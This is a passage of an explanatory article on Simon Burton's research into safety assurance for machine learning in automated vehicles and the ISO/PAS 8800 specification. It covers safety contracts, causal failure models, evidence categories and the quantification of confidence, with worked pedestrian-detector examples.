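# Simon Burton's research on safety assurance for machine learning in cars, and ISO/PAS 8800

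## Who Simon Burton is and the problem he works on

Simon Burton is a safety engineer who studies how to show that a vehicle function built with machine learning is safe enough for public roads. He spent about two decades in the car industry and now holds a chair at the University of York. The problem he works on begins with the specification. Under conventional safety standards, engineers specify in detail what software must do and then check the software against that specification. Nobody knows how to write such a specification for a pedestrian detector. Instead, people mark the pedestrians in a large collection of images, and a training procedure adjusts millions of numerical weights until the network's output mostly agrees with the marks. The marked images take the place of the specification, but nobody can tell from them what the network will do with a new image.

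Burton was working at the car supplier Bosch when he wrote *Zen and the art of safety assurance for machine learning*, a 2018 post on the University of York's site. In his example, a network might give an 83% probability that part of a video frame shows a pedestrian. In the next frame, which would look the same to a person, it might give the same object a 26% probability of being a pedestrian and a 67% probability of being a road sign. These figures are illustrative. No standard for safe machine learning functions existed at the time, and Burton thought engineers would have to drop much of their usual practice and argue safety from first principles.

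### Career

Burton grew up on the east coast of England, graduated in 1996 and first worked as a telecommunications programmer, according to Fraunhofer IKS's *Portrait of Simon Burton* (2023). He recalls in the University of York's *Spotlight profile* (2024) that he started a doctorate there in 1997 on the automated verification of safety-critical software. Fraunhofer IKS dates the doctorate to 2001, while Purdue University's reading list *Foundational Papers in Software Testing* dates the thesis to March 2002. The thesis is about generating tests automatically from graphical specifications. This method needs a specification to start from, which is missing in his later subject, machine learning.

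He then worked at DaimlerChrysler and Bosch, according to the University of York's *Our team* page. His last post at Bosch was Director of Vehicle Systems Safety, where he worked on strategies for making automated driving safe. York made him a visiting professor in 2019. In September 2020 he moved to the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems (Fraunhofer IKS) in Munich as Scientific Director Safety Assurance. By July 2024 he was back at York as Chair of Systems Safety and Business Lead of the Centre for Assuring Autonomy, a partnership with the Lloyd's Register Foundation. The University of York's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy* page lists the centre's launch under May 2024. As Business Lead, Burton works to get the centre's research into industrial use. He also convenes the international working group that produced ISO/PAS 8800, the automotive specification on safety and AI.

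In the 2024 profile, Burton groups his research under three questions: how safe is safe enough, how to engineer a system that safe, and how to argue that the engineers have succeeded. He does nearly all of this work with others. All eleven publications listed in January 2026 on White Rose Research Online's page *Items where authors include "Burton, Simon"* have co-authors.

### The basic concepts, with one car as the example

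Suppose a company wants to run a self-driving car in a city centre, and the car relies on a camera and a neural network to detect pedestrians.

One thing that can go wrong is a malfunction, for example when a memory chip fails and the detector's output freezes, or when a programming error makes the software skip every tenth image. *Functional safety* is the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions caused by hardware faults or systematic design errors. The standard for it in road vehicles is ISO 26262. Engineers model the system, work out how each component could fail and what would follow, and then remove the fault or contain it, for example by adding a second processor.

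Now suppose that every chip works and the code has no errors, but low sun washes out the camera image and the network misses a woman on a crossing. The network worked as built, but it was not good enough. *Safety of the intended functionality*, or SOTIF, is the absence of unreasonable risk from cases like this one and from foreseeable misuse, such as a passenger switching the system on where it should not run. ISO 21448 is the standard for SOTIF.

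Engineers call the detector's weakness in glare an *insufficiency*, a limitation that can lead to a hazard without any fault. This one is a performance insufficiency. If the company had forgotten to require that the car detect people in wheelchairs, the omission would be a specification insufficiency. The low sun is the *triggering condition*, the environmental circumstance that exposes the weakness.

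Some triggering conditions are obvious, and *Closing the gaps* (Burton and McDermid, 2023) gives the effect of lighting on cameras as an example. (John McDermid, a computer scientist, directs the York centre.) Engineers can deal with a known condition by changing the design or by restricting where and when the car drives. Other conditions are unknown until the car meets them, and those that combine several states of the car and its surroundings are hard or impossible to predict. Under ISO 21448, developers keep searching for triggering conditions and then argue that the undiscovered ones are sufficiently unlikely. Burton and McDermid object that the standard gives no guidance on how to set a number for "sufficiently unlikely". They also think some unknown conditions will always remain in systems this complex.

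The *operational design domain*, or ODD, is the set of roads, weather, traffic and other conditions in which the company designs the car to operate. For this car it might be the mapped streets of one city, at up to 50 km/h, without snow. Narrowing the ODD is also a safety measure. If the company forbids driving in the hours around sunrise and sunset, the car avoids most low sun, but it also can't serve most winter commuters.

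Finally, the company has to persuade somebody that all this is enough, using an *assurance argument*, or safety case. This is a structured, reviewable chain of claims, assumptions and evidence meant to show that a system is acceptably safe. ISO 26262 already requires one. For the detector, the top claim might be that the car detects pedestrians reliably enough throughout its ODD. Narrower claims about darkness, rain, low sun and partly hidden people would support it, and test results would support those claims.

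Safety engineers often draw such arguments in *Goal Structuring Notation*. A rectangle holds a claim, which the notation calls a goal. A parallelogram holds the strategy for splitting a goal into smaller ones, for example "argue over each lighting condition", and a circle at the bottom holds a piece of evidence, which the notation calls a solution. Other shapes hold assumptions and context, such as the definition of the ODD. Arrows show which elements support which. The Safety-Critical Systems Club published the third version of the notation's standard in 2021, and recent research on assurance cases, such as *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (2026), cites it. Drawing an argument makes weak support easier to spot, though it doesn't make the argument sounder. For example, a reviewer can easily see if the claim about low sun rests only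 on a few dozen photographs.

### The semantic gap

A safety case for the pedestrian detector has to define "reliably enough", which again raises the problem of the missing specification. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) analyses why the specification is missing. Burton wrote the paper with the York computer scientists Ibrahim Habli and McDermid, the hospital researcher Tom Lawton, the lawyer Phillip Morgan and the philosopher Zoe Porter, and it appeared in the February 2020 volume of *Artificial Intelligence*. It uses the term *semantic gap*, taken from a 2015 workshop paper by Carl Bergenhem and colleagues, for the difference between what designers intend a system to do and what they manage to specify.

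They trace the gap to three causes. The first is the complexity and unpredictability of the environment. A city street holds road users of different sizes, speeds and abilities, and it keeps changing, partly because people will behave differently once automated cars are common. The second is the complexity of the system. To cope with the street, the car needs several kinds of sensor, software to merge their readings, and algorithms to predict what other people will do. The third is the transfer of decisions from people to the machine. A person asked to drive from York to London will "fill in" the necessary details on the way, as *The Safety of Autonomy* (2024) puts it. Without a driver, developers must settle those details in advance, including what the car should do when no option is fully safe.

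Machine learning lets a network learn from examples what nobody can write down as rules, but Burton and his co-authors argue that this only moves the difficulty. Developers no longer have to derive a complete specification, yet they now have to show that the learned behaviour matches an intention they never fully wrote down. This seems right, and it explains why his later work is so much about evidence, since a test can show that the detector meets a requirement only if somebody has stated it.

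The paper also describes what developers were already doing about each cause, and the drawbacks of each measure. They simplify the environment by keeping the car to certain stretches of motorway or to a mapped part of a city, which limits what the car can do for the customer. They confine machine learning to narrow tasks and cross-check its output with other sensors, which adds components and cost. They hand some decisions back to a person, or have the car stop at the roadside when a situation is ambiguous, which also limits the function. The authors expect developers to relax these restrictions step by step as evidence accumulates.

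The paper's second example shows that the problem also arises outside cars. Burton and colleagues examine AI Clinician, a system that recommends doses of intravenous fluid and of drugs that raise blood pressure for intensive-care patients with sepsis. It sorts each patient into one of 750 states using 48 recorded variables, and it uses only the present state, ignoring the patient's history. A doctor can see that a patient already has too much fluid, but the software has only the electronic record, which omits some fluid losses, so it may recommend still more. The system was intended to treat the patient, but its specification amounted to moving the patient toward states that score well in the data. Testing is also difficult, because the direct way to test the advice is to follow it, which may be dangerous. The developers therefore estimated the value of the advice from clinicians' past decisions,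 assuming that those clinicians had also considered only the patient's present state.

The paper is a conceptual analysis and does not measure the gap for any real car. An engineer also cannot tell from the three causes which part of a specification is missing. In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) still describe gaps to close before AI-based autonomous systems reach the integrity of conventional safety-critical ones, and they expect some of the uncertainty to remain.

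### Blame and compensation

If nobody fully specified what the car should do, it is hard to say who is to blame when the car hurts someone. *Mind the Gaps* treats this difficulty as two further problems with the same three causes.

The *responsibility gap* concerns moral blame. On a view that goes back to Aristotle, a person deserves blame for an outcome only if they had relevant control over the action and relevant knowledge of what it was and what would probably follow. Ignorance that results from negligence does not excuse them. Both conditions are less fully met with a self-driving car, because the manufacturer's engineers could not fully put their intentions into the design or foresee how the car would behave on every street.

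The authors dismiss the trolley problem, the thought experiment in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless the driver steers it toward one. They say that no designer would specify such a choice, and that designers have the car drive conservatively so that it does not arise. In their own example, which is more ordinary and more useful, an obstacle blocks the lane and the only way past is to cross a solid line, which is illegal. Human drivers cross it anyway, and a car that stops dead instead may be hit from behind.

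For cases like that, Burton and colleagues recommend *reflective equilibrium*, a method they take mainly from the philosopher John Rawls. A mixed team of engineers, lawyers and others judges what the car should do in particular borderline scenarios, some of them found by simulation. The team compares those judgements with its general principles and with what is technically feasible, and revises either side until the two fit together acceptably well. This should help with the solid line, because the open question there is what people want. It looks much less helpful for the pedestrian detector. Everybody agrees that the car should detect the woman on the crossing, but the team can't work out by deliberation which patterns of pixels she might produce. Burton and colleagues concede that the method does not cover harm that results from events after the design phase.

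The *liability gap* concerns compensation for victims, which the paper analyses under English law as it stood in 2019. Under vicarious liability, if a delivery firm's employee drives carelessly and injures a cyclist, the firm must pay even if it did nothing wrong itself. This depends on the employee having committed a tort (a civil wrong), which a machine cannot do because it is not a legal person. A firm that replaces the employee with an autonomous system therefore avoids this liability, and the victim has to seek compensation elsewhere. The firm itself will rarely be at fault if it followed the manufacturer's instructions. Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, the manufacturer can be liable without fault, but the victim must prove a defect, and the manufacturer is not liable if the defect arose after it supplied the product. That is a serious obstacle when the software keeps learning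 or the streets change.

The authors point out that this rewards firms for replacing people with machines even where the machines are more dangerous. They want the law to be "tech neutral", neither encouraging nor discouraging a technology that poses the same risk to others as the old method. They propose a statute that would treat the system as a person only for the purpose of making its user liable, as an employer would be. For cars, though, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 had already made insurers liable to people injured by automated vehicles. In Britain, the liability argument is therefore weakest in Burton's own field and stronger for hospitals and for delivery machines outside the Act.

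### What Burton counts as AI safety

All of this concerns physical injury from machines that companies are building now, and Burton has said fairly consistently that this is what interests him. Soon after he joined Fraunhofer IKS, he told Hans-Thomas Hengl in *Interview with Simon Burton* that public worries about AI were partly justified. He meant worries about machine learning in safety-relevant functions, not Hollywood scenarios of hyperintelligent robots ruling over humans. He was concerned above all with perception, which he called the "Achilles' heel" of a system's safety.

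By 2024 he was describing the problem more broadly. In the University of York profile, he says that safe AI has to cover both the existential risk from runaway superintelligent systems and the many systems that can injure their users or bystanders today. He associates the existential risk with "the more dystopian minded groups of researchers", but adds that "we should not underestimate this risk either". He thinks that practical solutions for today's systems would let society have the benefits of AI, from better healthcare to safer roads.

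His methods address only the physical systems. Burton and McDermid expressly exclude artificial general intelligence and end-to-end learning, in which a single trained model would do the whole task. They write that both would raise open issues that need far more research and public debate. Even if systems that could independently adapt their own goals were feasible, they do not think anyone should consider them for safety-related tasks in an open environment such as a city street.

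## How weaknesses in a trained model become hazards

A company that cannot fully specify its pedestrian detector can still specify the minimum that the rest of the car needs from it. In *Making the Case for Safety of Machine Learning in Highly Automated Driving* (2017), Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann at Bosch proposed doing this with a *safety contract*, based on an idea from software engineering. The contract states that the detector's output meets certain guarantees whenever its input meets certain assumptions.

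In their example, the network must locate people from a distance X1 with a lateral accuracy X2. It may miss people at a rate of at most X3 (false negatives) and report people who are not there at a rate of at most X4 (false positives). The values are left open because they depend on the car. A faster car, for instance, has to detect a person from further away. The assumptions concern the car and the street, for example that the camera can resolve a person 100 m away and that the car can still brake for someone it detects only 10 m ahead. If the company later fits a weaker camera, the guarantees no longer hold, even though the network is unchanged.

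In *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, Burton (2022) considers "detect a pedestrian in the road" too superficial a guarantee. Engineers have to decide who counts as a pedestrian, from what distance the network must detect them, how much of them can be hidden, and how many wrong outputs in a row the car can tolerate before it does something unsafe. They may also require that small changes in lighting or sensor noise not change the output, and that the network's confidence scores match its accuracy, so that about 80% of the detections it reports with a confidence of 0.8 are correct.

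### The contract as a formula

In 2019, Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues wrote the contract as a formula in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, a paper mainly about how much trust test evidence deserves:

∀i ∈ I. A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

Here, I is the set of all possible inputs, and i is one input, such as a camera image. A(i) means that the input meets the assumptions, M(i) is the model's output, and G(i, M(i)) means that this output meets the guarantees. The whole line means that for every input that meets the assumptions, the output meets the guarantees. The paper's starting point is a stricter formula, M(i) = T(i), in which the output must equal the correct answer T(i) every time. Using that formula would require knowing the correct answer for every possible input, while the contract requires only a way to tell whether an answer is good enough.

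No real detector satisfies the contract for every input, since a single missed pedestrian makes the formula false. The 2019 paper therefore also has a version with a probability: given that the assumptions hold, the guarantees must hold with more than a set probability. Burton spells out in 2022 how to weight that probability. Let P(i) be the probability that the car meets input i in its ODD. The system is acceptably safe if

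(sum of P(i) over inputs where A and G both hold) ÷ (sum of P(i) over inputs where A holds) ≥ AC

AC is the *acceptance criterion*, the minimum probability of meeting the guarantees that counts as acceptably safe. Because of the weighting, a weakness in a scene the car encounters every day lowers the probability of meeting the guarantees more than the same weakness in a scene it encounters once a year.

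Unfortunately, nobody knows P(i) for a city street. Developers have a finite collection of test inputs, and from these they can calculate a *measured failure rate*:

λ = (number of samples where A holds and G fails) ÷ (number of samples where A holds)

They then check whether 1 − λ exceeds AC. Every sample counts equally in this calculation, so λ matches the rate on the road only if the test set has roughly the same mix of situations as the road. Burton acknowledges this and advises choosing inputs that reflect the expected distribution.

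An invented example shows how λ can be misleading. Suppose the company sets AC at 99.8%, which allows 200 failures in 100,000 inputs. Low sun makes up 5% of driving but only 1% of the tests, because the test crews mostly drove around midday. The model fails on 4% of low-sun inputs and 0.1% of all others.

| Per 100,000 inputs | Low-sun inputs | Failures in low sun | Failures elsewhere | All failures | Success |
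|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the tests | 1,000 | 40 | 99 | 139 | 99.86% |
| On the road | 5,000 | 200 | 95 | 295 | 99.71% |

The detector meets the criterion in testing but not in use, even though the test results were counted correctly. Collecting more test images in the same proportions wouldn't help, because it would only make the 99.86% figure more precise.

If the company has labelled its test images by lighting and knows how much of its driving happens in low sun, it can correct the figure by weighting each condition's failure rate by that condition's share of driving. The verdict is sensitive to low sun's share, and this detector passes only if that share is below about 2.6%. Low sun is one of the easier conditions to count because anyone can calculate the sun's position, but nobody has comparable figures for how often children step out from behind delivery vans.

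Other researchers have approached the weighting problem similarly. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) presents a reliability model for classifiers that combines evidence about robustness with the operational profile, which describes how often each kind of input occurs in use.

### From a gap in the data to an unsafe action

The formulas only count failures. To explain them, Burton adapts a model of dependable computing by Avizienis and colleagues, in which a fault leads to an erroneous state, which leads to a failure.

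In the low-sun case, the *cause* is that the company collected too few training images with the sun near the horizon. The resulting *insufficiency* is that the trained model recognizes people poorly against glare. This weakness has no effect while the sun is high. When the car turns west on a November afternoon, the glare acts as the *triggering condition*, and the model makes an *error* by classifying a crossing as empty when a woman is on it.

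She may still be safe, because the model's output passes through *post-processing*, software that looks for errors and compensates for them. It might compare the camera's result with a second calculation, discard results from images unlike any in the training data, or reject an implausible output, such as a person who vanishes from one frame to the next. If the post-processing catches the error, the car can slow down. Otherwise it drives on toward the crossing, which is the *unsafe action*.

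Burton counts an error as a safety-related failure only if it gets through post-processing and can lead to an unsafe action. His 2022 formulas therefore apply the guarantees to the output of the whole machine learning system, including the post-processing. A network's accuracy score alone is not enough to determine whether the car is safe, since a mediocre network with good checks on its output may be safer than an excellent one without them.

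Burton lists other possible causes besides too few images of one condition. One is "scalable oversight", the problem that people cannot check everything a system learns from. Another is ontological uncertainty, where developers don't know that some kind of situation exists. A third is distributional shift, where the world changes after training, for instance because people start riding a new type of scooter. The 2017 paper adds reuse of the network in a car with a different lens or a camera at a different height. The chain leaves out failing chips and programming errors in the computer that runs the model, which fall under functional safety.

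The causal model is useful mainly because engineers can intervene at each link. They can work forward by listing possible weaknesses and what each could cause, as in the long-established method of failure modes and effects analysis. They can also work back from a failure in a test drive to its cause. Burton urged the committees then writing standards to refer to a causal model of this kind. ISO/PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024) has a subclause on causal models, including a cause-and-effect chain.

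### Specification and performance insufficiencies

A weakness can lie in the contract as well as in the model. In *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, Burton and Herd (2023) relate the contract to the two types of insufficiency in ISO 21448.

A *performance insufficiency* means that the model falls short of what the contract requires. It may generalise poorly, behaving unpredictably in new situations, or lack robustness, giving different results for two nearly identical images. Burton and Herd trace such weaknesses partly to a mismatch between the task and the model. A very large network trained on a simple task may fit noise in its data, while a small network trained on little data may miss important relationships.

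With a *specification insufficiency*, the contract itself is wrong or incomplete. The company may have described the possible inputs badly, or chosen guarantees that together do not ensure the car avoids collisions. Its assumptions may have been right at launch but have since become outdated. Sometimes the people affected disagree about how much risk is acceptable, so no contract would satisfy everyone. Burton and Herd connect all these problems to the semantic gap.

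Ordinary testing finds performance insufficiencies much more readily than gaps in the specification. If the guarantees never mention people in wheelchairs, the detector can miss every one of them and still score 100%. The assumptions can hide a weakness in the same way. If the company in the invented example adds the assumption that the sun is at least 15 degrees above the horizon, low-sun inputs drop out of the calculation and the same network's success rate rises to 99.9%. This is legitimate if something reliably keeps the car off the road when the sun is lower. Burton says a safety case needs a separate argument that the assumptions are valid and stay valid in operation, but his 2022 paper does not develop one.

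### Three rows from the pedestrian-detection table

Burton applies the causal model to a pedestrian detector that comes from earlier work by Gauerhof, Munk and Burton (2018), *Structuring Validation Targets of a Machine Learning Function Applied to Automated Driving*. Its acceptance criterion is that, within any sequence of N images, the detector finds each pedestrian in the critical range often enough and accurately enough to avoid a collision. A single missed frame need not violate this. For each type of error, his table then gives the insufficiency, its cause, and possible measures during design and operation, with a metric for each measure. Three of its rows, without the metrics, are:

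| Error | Insufficiency | Cause | Measure during design | Measure during operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect classification | Lack of generalisation | Underspecification, scalable oversight | Balanced training set | None |
| False negative | Lack of generalisation | Underspecification, scalable oversight | Balanced training set | Comparison with other sensor data |
| False positive | Lack of generalisation | Distributional shift | None | Out-of-distribution detection |

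An incorrect classification might be a pedestrian the network labels as a road sign. The table lists no way to catch this error while the car is driving, so the company has to address it beforehand by balancing the training set. The metric for balance is how much of the ODD model the training images cover. For example, if the ODD model distinguishes six lighting conditions and the images include only four, two conditions are not covered.

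A false negative, such as the missed woman on the crossing, has the same cause and the same measure during design. During operation, a filter that removes false detections can't restore a pedestrian whom the network never reported, so the car needs a second source of information, such as radar, to compare with the camera's result. The metric for this check is *diagnostic coverage*, the proportion of errors it detects. Burton warns elsewhere in the paper that effective checks for false negatives may not exist.

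The false positive in the last row is caused by a change in the world after training, such as a new style of advertising pillar that the network mistakes for a person. The company could not have collected images of pillars that did not yet exist, so the table lists no measure during design. Instead, the car must recognise during operation that an input is unlike the training data, which is called *out-of-distribution detection*.

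These differences allow trade-offs between the two kinds of error. If post-processing can remove most false positives, developers can tune the network to miss fewer people, even if it then produces more false positives. Burton concludes that common benchmark scores, which combine both kinds of error in one number, are of limited use for safety.

### Four categories of evidence

To argue that the chain from cause to unsafe action is sufficiently unlikely to run to its end, Burton combines four categories of evidence.

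The most direct way to measure a system's failure rate is to test the whole system and count failures. A stricter limit requires a more precise estimate, and therefore more tests. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.2%, a company needs about 1,500 independent test inputs without a single failure. For a rate below one in a million, it needs about three million. Successive video frames don't count as independent, because they show almost the same scene. Burton also wants the test inputs to represent real driving conditions and to be good at exposing failures. These aims partly conflict, because a representative set contains few rare dangers, and adding more of them inflates the measured failure rate.

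Developers can test the model for specific weaknesses. They can check how it performs in each relevant class of situation, which in the example would reveal the 4% failure rate in low sun. They can measure how much they have to alter an image before the output becomes wrong. They can also examine how errors are distributed over time, because post-processing can filter out scattered errors more easily than consecutive ones. *STEAM & MoSAFE*, an independent paper from 2024, argues that the cause-and-effect model in the ISO standard lacks the concepts needed to identify and evaluate hazardous errors, and offers a refinement that covers their patterns over time. Burton also includes methods that look inside the network, such as heat maps of the pixels that influenced a result. He regards these mostly as support for other evidence, since they may not measure anything that directly leads to errors.

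*Measures during operation.* If the model's remaining errors are still too frequent, the company can show how many of them the car catches while driving. Suppose it adds a monitor to the detector in the example, and the monitor catches 60% of the low-sun errors in time for the car to respond safely. That leaves 80 of the 200 low-sun failures per 100,000 inputs on the road. Adding the 95 failures in other conditions gives 175, a success rate of about 99.83%, so the system passes. A diagnostic coverage of 47.5% would have been enough.

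The company should not measure the monitor by how well it recognises low sun. A monitor that raised an alarm at every low-sun image would catch all 200 errors, but it would also raise an alarm at 4,800 images that the model had handled correctly. The car would then spend 5% of its driving time slowing down, mostly unnecessarily.

*Measures during design.* If the argument is still too weak, developers change the system. They can collect different training data, choose another type of model, adjust the architecture or narrow the ODD. In the example, if extra low-sun images halved the failure rate in those conditions to 2%, the total would be 195 per 100,000, just inside the limit without any monitor. Developers then have to repeat the tests, because a model that improves in low sun may get worse at night. Burton expects several rounds of this. He also expects that, for many applications, no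 convincing argument will be possible unless the company reduces what the system has to do, for example by having it operate in fewer situations.

### The inference from evidence to safety

Burton combines the evidence in a formula, which in simplified form is:

(E₁ ≥ VT₁ ∧ OT₁ ≥ DC₁) ∧ … ∧ (Eₙ ≥ VTₙ ∧ OTₙ ≥ DCₙ) ⇒ind 1 − λ ≥ AC

E₁ is the result of testing one property of the model, such as robustness, and VT₁ is the *validation target* that result must reach. OT₁ is the proportion of the related errors that the car catches during operation, and DC₁ is the proportion it must catch. If all n properties reach their targets, developers infer that the system meets its acceptance criterion.

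The small "ind" marks the inference as inductive, so everything on the left can be true and the conclusion still false. Developers may have overlooked a property that matters, or set a target too low. Burton calls this step a "leap of faith" and says that developers should choose their evidence to make it as small as possible. He gives no way to measure its size or calculate the targets from AC. The conclusion is also about λ, which counts all samples equally, so developers still have to argue that λ resembles the failure rate on the road. In the example, the system with the monitor passes only while low sun makes up less than about 6.7% of driving. A company that launched in Munich and expanded to Oslo would have to check the share of driving in low sun again.

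The 2022 paper offers a framework and contains no experiment. The pedestrian table names metrics but gives no measured values, so it provides no evidence that a balanced training set reduces false negatives, or by how much. Burton asks researchers who propose safety methods to show that those methods reduce the overall rate of safety-related failures, and the entries in his own table still need to be tested by that standard.

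He also assumes supervised learning, in which developers train the model on labelled examples before the car goes on the road. He expects that others could adapt the principles to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, but he does not work out how. If a model kept learning while the car drove, its failure rate could change after the company had measured it. In 2017, he and his co-authors had already written that the hardest cars to validate are those that each keep learning separately on the road, unless developers can define in advance a complete set of limits within which the car stays safe.

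## Building the argument and measuring the doubt that remains

Burton's 2022 formula left a "leap of faith" between the evidence and the claim that the system is safe. A year later, he and Benjamin Herd, a colleague at Fraunhofer IKS, laid out an argument that breaks this leap into smaller steps so that a reviewer can find the weak ones.

### Five claims under one

Burton and Herd put the safety contract at the top of the argument, as the claim that the system meets its guarantees often enough whenever its assumptions hold. Five supporting claims concern specification, data, design, measured performance and operation.

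For the *specification* claim, the maker of the pedestrian detector has to show that it has described the possible inputs well enough and that its measurable requirements, such as tolerance of sensor noise, are together sufficient for safety. It must also know the model's remaining limits well enough for the rest of the car to compensate for them.

The *data* claim is about the images and their labels. The images must cover the ODD and the known triggering conditions, and the test images must be independent of the training images. People who label thousands of images make mistakes, and they may make more for some kinds of pedestrian than for others. Computer-generated images reduce this problem, but they may not look enough like real street scenes.

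Under *design*, developers argue that the type of model suits the task, that they have reduced its weaknesses, and that checks on its output catch enough of the remaining errors. They also have to account for the move from the laboratory to the car. Engineers often prune a network to fit a smaller processor, or run it with less precise arithmetic, and it may then behave differently from the version they tested.

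*Measured performance* includes tests of the safety requirements and of separate properties such as robustness. Developers can sometimes show robustness through formal verification, which proves mathematically that no small change to a particular image alters the output. The proof covers only that image and slight variations of it, and the technique does not yet scale to large problems.

The *operation* claim is that the company will notice and deal with problems after launch. The company needs ways to detect changes in the world, record failures, restrict the car's use and update the model without making it unacceptably worse in other conditions.

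### Where the doubt lies

A safety case can contain all five claims and still be unconvincing. In 2011, Richard Hawkins and colleagues proposed putting the reasons to trust a safety argument in a separate *confidence argument*. Engineers mark the points in the safety argument's diagram that need such reasons. Doubt at these points can concern the context (is the description of the ODD right?), the evidence (can we trust these test results?) or the inference (if the results are right, do they support the claim?).

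Burton and colleagues applied this idea to machine learning in their 2019 paper on confidence arguments. They wanted developers to justify four claims about any set of tests: that the tests can expose the faults that matter, that the samples represent the ODD, that a good score correlates with good performance on the road, and that the result extends to untested inputs.

They also ran a small experiment on partly hidden pedestrians. They trained a network on CityPersons, a public collection of street images, and examined its *feature maps*, the internal grids of numbers that respond to particular patterns. They picked out ten that responded mainly to the lower half of the body. On 383 test images from Munich, these maps were active for about 80 to 85% of pedestrians. When they masked the lower half of each person, the figure fell to between 5 and 25%.

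A count of missed pedestrians would not have revealed this dependence on legs. A test set with many partly hidden people may therefore still be a poor test if most of them have visible legs. The experiment gives a reason to doubt the test set, but it doesn't measure how many more people the network misses when their legs are hidden. In the one masked picture the paper prints, the network still finds the woman, and also mistakes a road sign for a person.

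Burton and Herd added a way to grade such doubts in 2023, using four levels from the economist Sheila Dow. For the pedestrian detector, the levels correspond roughly to these questions:

| Level | What the doubt concerns | Question about the detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Randomness in the world | How much do results vary by chance? |
| 2 | Precision of the estimate | How wide is the confidence interval around the failure rate? |
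| 3 | Completeness and relevance of the evidence | Do the test images cover the conditions that matter? |
| 4 | Understanding of the underlying structure | Do we know what kinds of pedestrian and street scene exist? |

At each level the uncertainty can be mild, severe or so great that it amounts to ignorance. Burton and Herd define a high-confidence argument as one whose uncertainty is only mild at all four levels. More testing mostly helps at level 2. It cannot resolve the uncertainty at level 4, where developers may not know what they have left out.

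One of Burton and Herd's entries covers the claim that the company has defined the input space well enough. The evidence for this claim is in doubt because nobody has a complete account of what counts as a pedestrian. A standard list of road users helps, but it is qualitative and may omit somebody, such as a person crawling after a fall. Burton and Herd therefore rate the uncertainty as potentially severe, or even ignorance, at level 4. They suggest requiring the car to detect every obstacle, human or not, which removes the need to define a pedestrian. The company could also restrict where the car drives, or keep collecting observations to test its definition. The obstacle rule looks like the best of these for avoiding collisions, but a car that must predict where people will walk still has to distinguish them from objects.

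### Turning doubt into numbers

The four levels show what kind of doubt an argument contains, but not how much it should lower a test score. Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, tried to calculate this with *subjective logic*, a form of probabilistic reasoning that keeps lack of evidence separate from evidence against a claim. An opinion about a claim has three parts that add up to 1: belief, disbelief and uncertainty. With r successes and s failures, they are:

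belief = r ÷ (r + s + 2)
disbelief = s ÷ (r + s + 2)
uncertainty = 2 ÷ (r + s + 2)

The 2 is a default setting that makes uncertainty large when there are few tests and small when there are many. Herd and Burton trained a network to recognise German traffic signs and measured its *recall*, the proportion of real construction signs it finds. It found 470 of 480, or about 98%. That gives a belief of 0.975, a disbelief of 0.021 and an uncertainty of 0.004. They converted the opinion into a probability distribution and took the lower end of its 95% interval as a more cautious estimate of recall, which was 95.6%.

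The next step, *trust discounting*, multiplies both belief and disbelief by t, the degree of belief, based on a second piece of evidence, that the test result is trustworthy. It then adds the amount removed to uncertainty. Herd and Burton first discounted the recall for calibration (how well the network's confidence scores match its accuracy), which reduced the lower bound to 94%. This step is debatable, because the count includes the ten missed signs however confident the network was about them. Discounting for gaps in the data makes more sense and can have a much larger effect. If the images cover 99% of the combinations of conditions in the ODD, the lower bound is 91%, and at 90% coverage it is 70%.

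A second example comes from Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation of Quantitative ML Safety Requirements*, and Burton used it again in a 2026 symposium paper. The target is a recall of 98%. The model passes 39,800 of 40,000 tests, or 99.5%, which seems comfortably above the target. However, a check of 1,000 labels finds three wrong, and only the supplier's assertion supports the claim that the test data are 99.5% representative. In the 2026 version, including these doubts lowers the estimated recall to 98.76% and its lower confidence bound to below the target.

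The exact figure depends on how one sets up the calculation. The traffic-sign formulas with their default settings give about 99.0% for the same inputs. The verdict is the same because the lower bound is about 97.2%, compared with 99.4% from the test counts alone. Another 40,000 tests would hardly change this bound, since almost all the uncertainty now comes from the labels and the supplier's assertion. If the data were only 95% representative, the same formulas would put the estimated recall at about 96.8%, so the figure for representativeness, which has the least evidence behind it, can decide whether the model passes.

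Some inputs are openly judgements. In *A deductive approach to safety assurance*, Herd, Zacchi and Burton (2024) had no measurements showing that a camera would stay within its working limits, so they assumed a verbal judgement, "very likely true with high confidence", and translated it into a belief of 0.874, a disbelief of 0.051 and an uncertainty of 0.075. They combined this with a measured recall of 98% and treated the system's behaviour when its assumptions fail as unknown. The top claim then had an expected value of 98%, with a lower bound of 89.6%.

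That expected value looks too high. The paper's table gives a 50% expectation that the system copes when its assumptions fail, and applying the ordinary rules of probability to that figure gives about 94% for the top claim. Herd and colleagues accept that no formalism can guarantee the confidence it computes, and Herd and Burton want further experiments on whether their intervals capture the real statistical uncertainty. Until somebody does those experiments, the method is more useful for finding which doubt matters most than for deciding whether a car may drive.

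### When a convincing argument is possible

In 2021, Burton, Iwo Kurzidem and colleagues did build a safety case they found convincing, for a simple function in chassis control, the part of a car's electronics that manages systems such as suspension and braking. According to Burton and Herd, the case was comprehensive because the team could determine the relevant properties of both the environment and the model with high certainty.

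The function used a form of *learning vector quantization*. Such a model stores typical examples, called prototypes, and assigns each new input the class of the nearest prototype. Engineers can inspect the prototypes and calculate how much an input would have to change before the model classified it differently. If the input consists of a few sensor readings with known ranges, they can also examine much of the range of inputs the model could receive. These checks are impractical for a deep network that processes camera images of a city street. The 2021 case is therefore good evidence that using machine learning does not in itself rule out a safety case, but it gives little reason to expect one for the pedestrian detector.

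Burton and Herd similarly argue that if engineers understand a system well, they may eventually build enough confidence by continuing to collect evidence, even when the environment is uncertain. An opaque network may also be acceptable if its task is simple and well defined. But they consider a convincing argument for acceptably low risk "not conceivable" with the methods of 2023 when the environment, task and system are all highly uncertain.

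### Could a company just drive far enough?

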